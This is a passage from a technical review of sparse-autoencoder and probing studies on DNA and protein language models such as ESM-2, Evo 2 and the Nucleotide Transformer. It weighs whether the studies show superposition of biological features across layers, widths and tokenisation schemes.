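Lindsey and colleagues tested DNA models by using linear probes and small nonlinear networks to classify fragments as coming from a bacterium or from a virus that infects bacteria. With fragments of up to 8,000 letters, the Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.951 after training and 0.583 with random weights. Another model, megaDNA, scored 0.910 after training and 0.260 with random weights. A probe's high score is therefore partly due to patterns that even an untrained network preserves. The nonlinear networks did only slightly better than the linear probes, so this distinction does not need a nonlinear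 readout. However, the test was easy for linear readouts, because they perform worst on rare features and half of the fragments were viral, a far higher share than in a bacterial genome.

### Width, layer and tokenisation

The dictionaries in these studies differ in so many ways that they cannot show how packing changes with width.

| Study | Model | Layer | Width | Latents | Latents per dimension | Active at once |
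|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million | 1 to 6 | 320 | 10,240 | 32 | varies |
| Murakami and colleagues | ESM-2, 8 million, fine-tuned | 6 | 320 | 10,240 | 32 | about 100 |
| Adams and colleagues | ESM-2, 650 million | several | 1,280 | 4,096 | 3.2 | 64 |
| Hou and colleagues | ESM-2, 650 million | 33 | 1,280 | 40,960 | 32 | about 46 |
| *Interpretable enzyme function prediction* | ESM C, 6 billion | 60 | 2,560 | 16,384 | 6.4 | 64 |
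| Brixi and colleagues | Evo 2, about 7 billion | 26 | 4,096 | about 32,768 | 8 | – |
| Kalra and colleagues | Evo 2, about 7 billion | 26 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 64 |

Two teams studied the same layer of Evo 2, one using eight latents per dimension and the other using one, so this ratio cannot measure packing. The contact results of Parsan and colleagues do not measure it either. Testing the effect of model width would require training autoencoders with matched settings on several sizes of ESM-2 and counting the distinct features each recovers.

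Using the same settings for every layer, Adams and colleagues found the most family-specific latents in some of the early and middle layers and fewer in later ones. Latents that are active over long stretches were also more common in earlier layers. This agrees with the prediction that the middle layers hold the most context features and that features merge near the output. But a family-specific latent is only a rough stand-in for a packed feature. Their number could fall in later layers because the model merges family features, or because other features take up more of the 64 places for active latents.

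Simon and Zou's autoencoders show a similar pattern. Simon and Zou replaced each layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance was lost, counting the effect of setting the layer to zero as a 100% loss. The loss rose from 0.4% in layer 1 to 1.6% in layer 4, then fell to 0.7% in layer 5 and 0% in layer 6. A middle layer with more packed features would be harder to reconstruct. However, the autoencoders had slightly different settings, and a loss of 0% in the last layer requires preserving only the few directions that affect the output.

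The last layer contains more than the 19 directions that its predictions need. Hou and colleagues found their motif and domain latents there, which supports the expectation that earlier features can remain in the vectors after they stop being useful. A large dictionary at the last layer therefore doesn't show that the output uses thousands of features.

All the dictionaries in the table describe single positions. *PairSAE* (2026) applies the method to networks that predict how several molecules fold together and keep a vector for each pair of positions. Contact between two residues can therefore be a feature of a single vector. At the 1.3% contact rate mentioned earlier, this feature's kurtosis would be about 75, so it could share dimensions with other features of a pair (own calculation).

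None of these studies isolates the effect of tokenisation by comparing similar autoencoders on a model that reads single letters and one that reads longer tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* covers only HyenaDNA, a narrow model that reads single nucleotides. It trains autoencoders on windows of about 32,000 letters of human DNA and compares their latents with sites on chromosome 14 where regulatory proteins bind. The short motifs at these sites are rare enough to share dimensions, but a test on one model cannot show whether its narrow width or its single-letter tokens increase superposition.

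The probes of Lindsey and colleagues do not fill this gap, because the weak and strong models each include one that reads single letters and one that reads longer tokens. DNABERT-2 and Caduceus did worst, while the Nucleotide Transformer and Evo 2 did well. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the weak results to mostly or entirely human training data, which would leave a model with little knowledge of bacteria and their viruses.

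### Packed or rotated features

The autoencoder's training cannot explain all of these results. The biological latents disappear when the model's weights are random, changing some of these latents changes the model's predictions as expected, and the prophage latent detects prophages in many genomes. The training does affect how finely the latents divide the biology, and the experimenter chooses how many latents there are.

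A rotation is harder to rule out, partly because the label tests use too few labels. Even if all 433 of Simon and Zou's labels had been separate recoverable features, there would have been only 1.35 features per dimension. Hou and colleagues tested 270 motifs and 400 domains in a layer of width 1,280, so even a perfect result would have given about 0.5 features per dimension (own calculation). In both layers, the labels that latents did match were few enough for each to have its own direction perpendicular to the others.

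Simon and Zou's descriptions of latents come closer to showing a packing above 1. Claude described a random sample of 1,200 latents, then used the descriptions to predict how strongly each latent would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.72. About 600 latents had a correlation at least that high, nearly twice the width of 320 if they all come from one layer (own calculation). But the descriptions could overlap, since a description of one kinase latent might predict another's response equally well. The test also used only the highest activation in each protein, so it did not check whether the descriptions could distinguish different sites within a family.

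Superposition is still a plausible explanation, given how many protein families there are and how many latents respond to only one of them. Researchers could test this directly with the classification by Adams and colleagues, because InterPro has many times more families than the layer has dimensions. They could count the different families for which at least one latent passes the threshold, rather than the number of family-specific latents. With 4,096 latents, the count could reach 3.2 families per dimension if each latent identified a different family. A count well above 1,280, the number of dimensions in the layer, would be hard to explain by a rotation alone if a joint fit also showed that the families have their own directions and are not just combinations of fewer, more general features.
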